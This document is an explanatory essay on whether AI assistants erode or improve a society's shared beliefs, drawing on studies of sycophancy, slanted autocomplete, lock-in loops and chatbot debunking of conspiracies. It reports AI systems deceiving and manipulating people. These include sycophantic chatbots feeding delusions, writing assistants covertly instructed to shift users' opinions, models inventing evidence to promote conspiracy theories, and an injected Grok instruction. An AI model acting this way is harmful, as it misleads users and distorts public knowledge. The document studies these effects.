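Experiments on people give some support to the idea that selection matters. In a number game reported in *A Rational Analysis*, people who saw unselected examples found the hidden rule about five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people moved away from their first leanings even though the chatbot favoured those leanings, which is consistent with giving extra weight to unwelcome arguments.

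The simulated percentages are not forecasts, because Chandra and colleagues chose the strength of the evidence, the length of the conversation and the 99% threshold somewhat arbitrarily. They report that other values change the overall rates but not the pattern. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out that the model makes a mechanism plausible but does not show how often that mechanism operates in real users.

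It also leaves out other people. Ghosh and colleagues added them in a follow-up, *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), where a few well-connected, well-informed "teachers" could correct a simulated society's false belief. But the researchers had the teachers move steadily towards the truth and ignore everyone else's opinions, which makes the false belief much easier to correct.

Real delusional conversations also involve more than one fact per round about a fixed yes-or-no question. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots described the user as having grand significance in 37.5% of their messages. They also often rephrased and extended the user's ideas, so she could end up believing something she had never proposed.

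Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A model with influence in both directions fitted better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the odds of another from the user by about half and roughly tripled the odds of another from the chatbot. The order of messages can't prove cause, and these people had severe experiences and chose to donate their logs. Still, the result suggests that Chandra and colleagues' simulation leaves out a factor, because its bot chooses each reply without regard to its earlier ones. A real chatbot tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies, which remain part of the text it responds to, so it may keep a delusion going after the user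 has begun to doubt it.

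## The view that a society's ability to work out the truth together could decline

Some researchers worry less about people in delusional spirals than about ordinary users, who ask an assistant sensible questions and mostly get good answers. If nearly everyone relies on the same few systems, a society could get worse at working out the truth together even as individuals become better informed. Few people would be in a position to notice this decline, whereas someone in a delusional spiral often has relatives or a doctor who can see that something is wrong.

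The argument has five steps, and the evidence gets thinner towards the end:

1. People ask assistants instead of asking each other or reading original sources. Researchers have measured this for some kinds of question.
2. Many people's beliefs then depend on the same source, so they make the same mistakes. Surveys have measured the dependence, but the shared mistakes are only plausible.
3. Fewer people check the answers. This is plausible, and the evidence is indirect.
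4. Newspapers, forums and other institutions that produce knowledge lose audience and income. Researchers have measured lost visits, but a resulting loss of knowledge is conjecture.
5. New models learn from text that older models wrote or influenced, which preserves old errors. AI text does get into training data, but lasting harm to a society's beliefs is conjecture.

Suppose a city caps rents and the local paper finds that landlords are evading the cap. Residents get the story from an AI assistant and stop visiting the paper's website, so the paper lets its housing reporter go. A year later, landlords have found a new way around the cap and nobody has reported it. The next model is trained on the old articles and thousands of AI-written summaries of them, so its answer is out of date, and residents have no newer article to check it against.

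The best evidence that people ask each other less comes from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported in 2024 that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with Russian and Chinese forums whose users had limited access to it. Pew studied visits to original sources by tracking the browsing of 900 Americans in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to those without one. Some of that gap may reflect the kinds of question that produce a summary. Neither study measured effects on journalists' jobs or public knowledge.

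People may keep checking what they hear, but use the same chatbot to do it. Most of the Americans who used chatbots for election information told Pew that they used them to check things they had heard elsewhere. Such checking helps if a neighbour repeats a false rumour from the pub, but does little if the neighbour got it from the same chatbot.

A shared source also lets one company change what many people hear at once. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical developer that makes its assistants more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. If training had treated anger about policing as abusive, the change might mute that anger but not anger about taxes. Outsiders would be unlikely to find out which setting had changed.

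### How individuals can improve while the majority gets worse

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed why a crowd can be wiser than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a rent cap reduced building, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98

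C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 101 people are right. The majority does so well because individual errors mostly cancel out.

Now suppose all 101 adopt the answer of one assistant that is right 80% of the time. Each person does better than before, but the vote now consists of 101 copies of one opinion, so the majority is right only 80% of the time. It used to be wrong on one question in 50 and is now wrong on one in five. Most of the damage occurs well before everyone has switched:

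| People who adopt the assistant's answer | Average person is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| 21 of 101 | 64% | 86% |
| 31 of 101 | 66% | 80% |
| All | 80% | 80% |

When the assistant is wrong, its 21 users all vote the wrong way, so the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 80 people vote the right way. That happens about 28% of the time.

The result holds only if people do better than chance on their own. If most people share a misconception and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adopting the assistant's answer raises that to 80%. This is why some researchers welcome convergence on AI answers. The theorem gives reason to worry about convergence on questions where people are individually unreliable but make different mistakes.

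Voting is only part of how people work things out together. An essay on AI and democratic publics from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a ten-year dispute over the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donor families who had different ideas of fairness. Most participants eventually accepted a compromise. An AI assistant could draft a similar one in a minute, but the essay argues that people accept compromises partly because of the relationships they build while arguing. It leaves open how AI will affect those relationships. Campaigns that send each voter a customised appeal may weaken them, while a system that finds common ground between groups might help.

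### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

People can pick up an assistant's opinion without asking for it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and had been secretly instructed to argue one side.

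People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations, and the assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction.

Laziness explains only part of this. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side. Few participants noticed the slant, and even among those whose own view the assistant opposed, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

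The newest experiments, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested 2,582 people on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, on a scale from 1 to 5, people with a slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position. Those who accepted none of its suggestions also shifted, and a disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes didn't protect people from the effect. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the same arguments had less effect as a static list, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the effect. An argument that appears in the middle of a person's own sentence may feel more like their own thought.

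Almost half a point on that scale is about 12 points out of 100, compared with an average of 9.4 for the AI persuaders in the British experiments. The comparison is rough because the issues and participants differed, but it suggests that autocomplete can influence opinions about as much as open argument.

These researchers deliberately gave their assistants a strong slant, so an ordinary assistant would presumably have a weaker effect. It would still have some slant because, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out, any assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of experiments, calls deliberately built-in bias "a very plausible scenario", according to Scientific American.

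The influence can also spread beyond the writer, because other people read the post and take it for her own opinion. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines this problem. It matters for working out the truth together because people judge what is reasonable partly by what others seem to think.

### Whether ideas and wording become more alike

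AI may also narrow the range of ideas in a society without favouring any side. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of this. In one, people looked for ideas with either ChatGPT or a creativity tool that didn't use AI. Each ChatGPT user's ideas were about as varied as anyone else's, but different ChatGPT users' ideas were more alike, so a user looking over her own list would see nothing wrong. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found something similar in 2024 when they gave writers story ideas from an AI. Readers rated the stories as more creative, but the stories were more alike.

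Another study in the review found that essays written with AI help were more alike, and that the similarity persisted when the writers went back to working alone. Persistent similarity would be more worrying, since it suggests a lasting change in how people think. But the study had only 54 participants, and only nine of those who had used AI came back to write without it.

Post-training is one likely cause of reduced variety in models' answers. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues cite research in which several models' answers had about half as much entropy, a measure of variety, after training on human preferences as before. In another study, models simulated 277 professional philosophers, and the simulated philosophers agreed on questions where the real ones disagree.

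Similarity isn't always harmful. If a thousand people ask whether it is safe to stop taking a blood-pressure tablet suddenly, they should all get much the same answer. A narrower range of ideas does harm when it leaves out the right idea, or one that would have led someone to it. The studies of essays and stories don't test whether this happens.

### When an assistant learns from the people it teaches

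None of these experiments lasted long enough for users' changed ideas to enter the next model's training data. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with authority and then learn them again from people who have become more confident in them. This loop could lead to lock-in, where one belief becomes so dominant that the alternatives disappear and contrary evidence barely affects it.

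In one mathematical model, an assistant and a group of people estimate an unknown quantity, such as how much a rent cap has lowered rents. Each person keeps making her own imperfect measurements and tells the assistant what she believes. The assistant combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result to all of them. She treats this report as independent evidence, although her own opinion went into it, so she counts some of her evidence twice and becomes overconfident. The assistant then learns from her overconfident belief.

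Let λ₁ be the weight that the assistant gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the assistant's, where 1 means as much as to one's own. Lock-in occurs when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Each trip round the loop multiplies the confidence already in it by this number. If the number is below 1, the repeated confidence fades and everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, the repeated confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady pace, so the early measurements determine the answer, errors included. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

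This is less alarming than it sounds. In the model, a "false" belief is any value other than the exact truth, so people who lock in early may still be nearly right if their first measurements were good. An assistant with a billion users also can't give each of them much weight. If the weights it gives them add up to 1, then (N − 1) × λ₁ is 1, and lock-in occurs only if people trust the assistant more than themselves, as some do, at least on subjects they know little about.

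Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline would benefit the young. On every topic, opinions began divided and converged near one extreme. The simulated people had instructions about how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence. Because the same model played everyone, the result may also reflect that model more than it reflects people.

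The researchers took their real-world data from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through a website other than ChatGPT's own. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. If the loop narrows ideas, this variety should decline over time, and its trend should turn downwards when a model trained on newer human text replaces an old one.

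The results were mixed. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates with available data. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and are not certain why variety dropped. People may use a new version of the model for different tasks. Variety of concepts is also a poor measure of variety of belief, because two users who write about abortion from opposite sides may count as similar.

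There is better evidence that training on a narrow range of text can damage a model. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lose the rarer material, which could include minority views and little-known facts. Other researchers have found that developers can largely prevent this by keeping the original human text in the training data. This preserves old knowledge, but it can't supply news articles that reporters never wrote.

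### Culture that no longer depends on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, take the argument much further by describing culture as a competition between ideas, practices and values, which until now have depended on people to survive. Recipes and currency spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful ideas spread too, but a society that adopted one harmful enough to ruin it tended to fail, and the idea usually disappeared with it. This put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become.

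AI could weaken that limit because it can create, select and pass on ideas without people. Ideas might then spread because they are easy for machines to process and repeat. The paper's example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and that text became training data. Later models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

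People would have good reasons to let AI take over more of their culture. It offers patience and affection that many can't get from other people. Once much of a society's conversation passes through AI, anyone who refuses to use it misses that part of the conversation. Kulveit and colleagues add that societies took decades to learn about spam and online radicalisation, and may not have that long to develop defences against much more persuasive systems.

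In the milder outcome they describe, human culture flourishes but has little influence. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and a wider reach than before but remain marginal in modern states. In the worst outcome, AI systems sustain ideologies that harm people, and those ideologies no longer die out with their human followers.

Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working without it. If the work people produce with AI doesn't reflect their values, culture can drift even though a human approves every article and speech.

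These claims rest on argument rather than measurement. The Sydney case does show that a pattern can pass from one model to others through public text. But people noticed the problem, and companies now usually correct it by modifying their models to suppress the pattern.

### Resistance, rivals and earlier media

Such corrections are central to Jedlička's objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would limit the harm, such as political opposition, social conflict and changes in attitude. People respond to what they think is happening, so fear of AI's influence could turn them against it long before it dominated their culture, just as a rumour of insolvency can start a run on a sound bank.

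Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that people may notice but still fail to act together, because the companies that profit from AI can spend those profits on shaping laws and public opinion. That is possible, but it is a prediction about politics, and there are historical examples for and against it.

Trust in assistants can fall. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that, in an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less persuasive after participants read that its training data favoured the other party. In the lock-in model, less trust weakens the feedback loop. But the participants disagreed with most economists on the economic questions they discussed, and ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful. Their distrust helped them keep their independence and, if the economists were right, also made them less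 likely to correct their mistakes.

Another objection is that people never formed their beliefs independently. Suppose that on half of all questions everyone repeats one newspaper, which is right 60% of the time, and on the other half each person judges independently and is also right 60% of the time. The majority of 101 people is then right 79% of the time, so relying on an assistant that is right 80% of the time would not make them less accurate. The effect of assistants therefore depends on how much more people would share their errors than they already share those of newspapers, schools and friends, which nobody has measured. Assistants do cover more subjects than a newspaper, since people also ask them about their medicines and their relatives.

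A second essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI to markets, bureaucracies and opinion polls, which have always reduced a complicated world to simple summaries. Every summary leaves something out, and on this view AI has its own gaps. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let traders buy grain without inspecting it, but also let the owners of grain elevators profit at farmers' expense by mixing grades. The result was far worse in Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain that people needed, and more than 30 million starved.

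Competition between AI companies should help. If 101 people were split evenly among three assistants, each right 80% of the time and with independent errors, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. It would take nine such assistants to get back to 98%. But if more than half of the people use one assistant, its answer is always the majority answer, and ChatGPT reaches about nine in ten American chatbot users. Rival models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The Knight essay suggests that small, cheap models could make the industry less centralised, though this would do little to make errors more independent if the models all learned from the same text.

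It is also hard to say what would refute the argument, because even if knowledge doesn't seem to be declining, the erosion may just be slow. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking what share of widely consumed content is made by people rather than AI, and how common close relationships with AI become. These figures would measure the spread of AI, but a society that reads mostly AI-written text could still correct its errors quickly.

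A better test would be to ask many people factual questions with known answers and check whether those who rely on the same assistant increasingly make the same mistakes. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a browser extension to alter chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users, which could show whether the assistant caused the shared mistakes. If heavy users' errors were no more alike than other people's after a year or two, the second step of the argument would fail and the argument would be much weaker.

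### Assistants with several voices

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues blame much of the problem on assistants that answer in a single, confident voice, which gives the user a finished answer and little reason to question it. They propose showing several characters side by side instead, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher. The user could adjust how many there were and how much they disagreed, and would have to weigh their answers herself.

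The evidence for this view is still indirect. In a trial with 94 university students, those whose chatbot asked probing questions instead of giving answers scored higher on reflective thinking and on their research projects. That chatbot had only one voice, but in another experiment, a group of AI agents changed people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues take this as a sign that several voices can broaden people's views, but they also warn that a group of characters that mostly agree could put more pressure on the user than one assistant would.

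The characters would also usually run on the same underlying model. They might remind someone asking about rent caps that landlords and tenants disagree, which helps if she is choosing between values. But if the model is wrong about a fact, the sceptic and the fact checker will probably be wrong too, so in Condorcet's terms the four characters are closer to one juror than to four.

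## The view that AI moves people towards evidence and expert opinion

Relying on a few similar AI systems is less worrying if they are more accurate than the sources people used before. Someone who asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism will almost always get the answer most scientists would give. On a social network, she might have found a stranger's video claiming the opposite. In early 2026 three writers argued that this difference could pull public opinion back towards evidence and expertise.

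In *Pro-social media*, Dylan Matthews calls a medium "diverging" if it exposes people to more varied accounts of the world and so splits their sense of reality, and "converging" if it does the reverse. The printing press was diverging, because it let Protestants spread their ideas as earlier heretics could not, and let scholars compare texts and notice contradictions. American network television was converging, because in the mid-1960s 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts, which relied heavily on official sources.

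Matthews compares social media to the press and chatbots to television. A social network picks different posts for each user, while a chatbot gives much the same answer to anyone who asks the same question without much context. For example, after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok replied that she had not, which many of the conservatives in the discussion did not want to hear. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar answers.

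According to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, people ask Grok to check posts on X thousands of times a day. On one day they asked about a true claim that air-conditioning firms mark up refrigerant by 1,000% to 2,000%, and a false one that Keir Starmer and Bill Gates wanted to eliminate livestock by 2030.

The philosopher Dan Williams developed the argument further in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), which Roper quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026). In the quoted passages, Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, and that language models are "a technocratising force" that shifts it back. Companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone. A partisan or unreliable assistant would be a worse product, and dangerous falsehoods could damage a company's reputation or lead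 to legal action.

Williams also expects people to accept expert opinion more readily from a chatbot than from an expert. A doctor on television can't answer every viewer's doubts and may sound condescending. A chatbot can take a user through the evidence on vaccines for as long as she likes, and she can change her mind without embarrassment. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya reports that Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, which would have gathered facts scientifically and explained them to citizens and policymakers.

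According to Hvylya, Williams calls the idea "highly speculative" and says it comes mostly from his own use of chatbots. He expects an effect only "at the margin". Hvylya also reports that Williams thinks bringing immigration policy closer to voters' preferences would probably reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in the media.

### A test with simulated voters

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to measure the effect for a column published on 28 March 2026. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies his data as the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. According to the fullest account of the method, by the critic James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, gave half of them opinions based on the survey, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He estimated each user's final opinion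 as a weighted average of the user's opening opinion (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%).

*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, quotes the results. Every chatbot nudged users away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them about equally towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never endorsed claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

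The averaging produces much of this convergence by itself. Suppose a chatbot's reply always scores 45 on a 0–100 scale. A user who starts at 90 ends at 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 45 = 81, and one who starts at 10 ends at 17. The gap between them shrinks by 20%, from 80 points to 64. It would shrink by the same percentage whatever the reply's score, as long as both users got the same reply. The data can show where the chatbots' replies fall on the scale and how much they vary with the user, but not how far real people would move.

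Burn-Murdoch took the 20% weight from the British persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It is plausible, since an AI that moves someone 9.4 points from 50 towards 100 has closed about 19% of the distance. But as Rosen-Birch points out, those AIs had instructions to persuade, and a chatbot answering a question about rent caps usually has none. The formula also leaves out an important effect of flattery. Under the formula, a user at 90 stays at 90 when a chatbot agrees with her, but Rathje and colleagues found that validating chatbots made real people more extreme.

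The blog From Arse to Elbow also questions the scale. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, it concluded that the survey data exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. A chatbot that moves people away from that position is therefore not moving them away from the fringe.

Moving people towards the centre is also different from moving them towards the evidence. On climate change, the expert consensus doesn't lie halfway between the scientists and the sceptics, and according to the blog, traditional media undermined that consensus by airing both sides for balance. Even conclusive evidence that chatbots make people more moderate wouldn't show that they make people better informed.

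### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Experiments with real people provide better evidence. In the founding study, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, while a control group discussed a neutral subject with the same AI. The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

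Many psychologists had thought that people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy needs, such as feeling in control, and so would not respond to evidence. The result suggests that many believers had never heard a good answer to their reasons. Someone who doubts the official account of 9/11 because burning jet fuel can't melt steel may not have heard that steel loses about half its strength long before it melts. A general leaflet about conspiracy theories would probably not mention this, but a chatbot can explain it as soon as the person gives that reason.

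In follow-up experiments, the same researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI lost most of its effect when they barred it from using facts and evidence, while changing its manner mattered much less. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found in 2025 that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a person. This counts somewhat against Williams's point about condescension. Freedom from embarrassment may make people more willing to ask a chatbot, but facts seem to account for most of the persuasion once they do.

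Later trials tested the method on subjects that seemed harder. Costello and colleagues worked with the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, on a trial with more than 1,200 people who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. Talking to the debunking AI reduced those beliefs by roughly a sixth. Hou and colleagues reported in 2025 that a chatbot for parents increased HPV vaccination among schoolgirls, so the effects can extend to behaviour as well as survey answers.

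AI can also narrow political divisions without arguing for a side. In experiments published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that an ordinary assistant may have a similar effect just by giving advice.

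### Whether truth has an advantage

In the conspiracy trials, the researchers told the AI to argue for the side with the better evidence. The AI might have persuaded people because it was right, or because it could produce many relevant claims, in which case it could also persuade them of falsehoods. The truth advantage is the idea that people are more easily moved towards true claims than false ones. It is plausible because true claims usually have more and better evidence, and people tend to respond more to strong arguments than weak ones. But a persuader who is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

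Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and took part only if they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. The AI was allowed to invent evidence in all four studies except the third.

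The table shows how much belief changed in each case. The last two columns cover only the conversations in which the AI was told to promote the theory.

| Model | Told to promote (points) | Told to debunk (points) | Tried to promote | Supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 97% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 97% | 23% |
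| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The safeguards in the standard version made no clear difference. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.

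Participants also rated the misleading version of GPT-4o well. In the first study, they thought it gave more new information and stronger arguments than the debunking version, and found it less adversarial and about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after misleading conversations and by 0.37 after debunking ones. That gap is small, though, and across all four studies combined, the debunking version did better on both trust and ratings. The safer conclusion is that misleading people did not lead them to rate the AI poorly or lose trust in it.

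With the safeguards removed, large changes of mind were more common in the debunking group, where 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the promoting group. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading AI convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while the debunking AI persuaded fewer people to give theirs up more fully.

Corrections worked too. After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false claims, and a second AI rebutted those claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points in the first study, ending about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had been 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%. Conditions for the correction were unusually good, because it came immediately, addressed exactly what the person had heard, and began with an admission that the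 AI had misled them. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably have none of these advantages.

The researchers had no control group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. They chose undecided people to make the comparison fair, so the results don't show that an AI could convince a confident sceptic.

If a conversation with AI can move people about 12 points towards the truth or away from it, the effect on a society's beliefs depends on how many of each kind take place. With nine honest conversations for every misleading one, the average shift would be 9.6 points towards the truth. With equal numbers, it would be zero. The optimistic view therefore requires most conversations to be with systems that try to be accurate, because it can't assume that truth will win whenever both sides have equally good AI. This requirement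 is probably met at present, since companies don't usually tell their assistants to promote conspiracy theories.

### What an instruction to be accurate does

In the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, while its debunking stayed about as effective as before. In 15% of the conversations where it was meant to promote a theory, the AI did not argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its earlier effect. By a rough calculation, the conversations where it did not argue for the theory account for a little under half of the overall loss in persuasive effect, and its weaker effect in the other conversations accounts for the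 rest.

Belief still rose by 4.6 points overall, even though only 6% of the supporting claims were false. The AI did this by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context, much as an honest partisan might when arguing for a rent cap. A fact-checker examining its sentences one at a time would find little to object to. Telling the AI to make each claim accurate is therefore only a partial safeguard. The evidence for it is also weaker than for the main results, because the researchers did not register this study in advance.

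GPT-5.2 came closer to refusing altogether. When instructed to argue for the conspiracy theory, with permission to lie, it complied in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined to take part in 16%. On average, the people it was supposed to convince became 14 points less convinced. OpenAI's GPT-4o had complied 97% of the time, so a company can evidently change this behaviour from one model to the next. Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly complied, which shows that such resistance doesn't simply come with greater capability.

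### What people would post

False beliefs do more harm if the people who hold them pass them on. In the fourth study, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to post it. When the AI debunked the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. When the AI promoted the theory, the proportion who would post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, a borderline statistically significant result, and by less with Gemini.

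In conversations where the AI followed its instructions, debunking affected posts about three times as much as promoting did. The difference remained among people whose beliefs had not moved in the AI's direction, so changes in belief can't explain it. People may be more careful in public because sharing something false could damage their reputation.

This is probably the most encouraging result for the optimistic view, since it suggests that false beliefs planted by an AI would spread less readily than corrections. But nobody posted anything, and people can act on a belief without sharing it. A voter who becomes 15 points more suspicious of an election result may say nothing online and still not vote in the next election.

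Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, and that this trust was among the strongest predictors of how much people were persuaded. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, and political views made no reliable difference. Williams hopes that people will trust chatbots more than they trust experts, but the same trust would make them more vulnerable if someone changed what the chatbots tell them.

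### When the experts are wrong

Following expert opinion misleads people when the experts are wrong. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. An AI assistant that repeated the official position that month would have misinformed millions of people.

From Arse to Elbow adds that some of today's fringe opinions may turn out to be right. In the experiments of Costello and colleagues, a fact-checking AI classified 91% of participants' conspiracy theories as false, but one of the common topics was the hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely than a natural one, though with low confidence. An AI that talked someone out of that hypothesis may not have brought them closer to the truth.

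A strong consensus can also make mistakes harder to correct. Matthews, who is broadly hopeful about convergence, gives an example from the age of network television. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later Smith could say the same things without trouble because opinion had changed. People outside the consensus had helped to change it, and such people are less likely to be heard when a medium steers everyone towards the prevailing view.

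Williams concedes much of this. Hvylya quotes him admitting that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that language models might reduce the diversity of views. But he argues that chatbots should be compared with the sources people really use, such as social media, partisan news and individual experts with their own opinions. By that comparison, even a fallible expert consensus can be a better guide to vaccines than a popular podcast.

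AI might make individual experts easier to challenge. Lionel Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, expects it to reduce experts' "intellectual market power". His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who insisted in 2020 that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine was a remedy for COVID-19. In a television debate in June 2026, Raoult still answered criticism by pointing out that he was a doctor and a scientist. Few viewers could have argued with him about the evidence on their own, but someone with a chatbot can ask it what the trials found.

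AI can also seek agreement without hiding dissent. In experiments by Tessler and colleagues, the AI's successful statements included the minority's criticisms while still reflecting the majority's position. An assistant could do something similar by explaining who disagrees with the experts and why. That would suit a question such as rent caps, where economists can estimate the effect on construction but have no special authority on how much a tenant's security is worth.

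### Who chooses the slant

Chatbots favour expert opinion only as long as their owners want them to. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, warns that whoever controls the most widely used models will be able to filter what people learn, partly by choosing which of the models' biases to correct. Roper thinks AI companies have even less interest in challenging the powerful than newspapers, which have always had rich owners.

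Williams answers that owners have commercial, legal and reputational reasons to keep their models accurate. Matthews adds that Grok doesn't share Musk's politics, even though Musk's company trained it. Because companies train their models on much the same text, a model's default answers may be fairly hard to change. Burn-Murdoch's results only partly support this, because Grok was to the right of the other chatbots.

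However, an owner can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed at once because the remarks were out of place. A subtler change might go unnoticed. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a few lines of instructions were enough to make most of the models mislead people, and participants did not find the misleading AI more biased.

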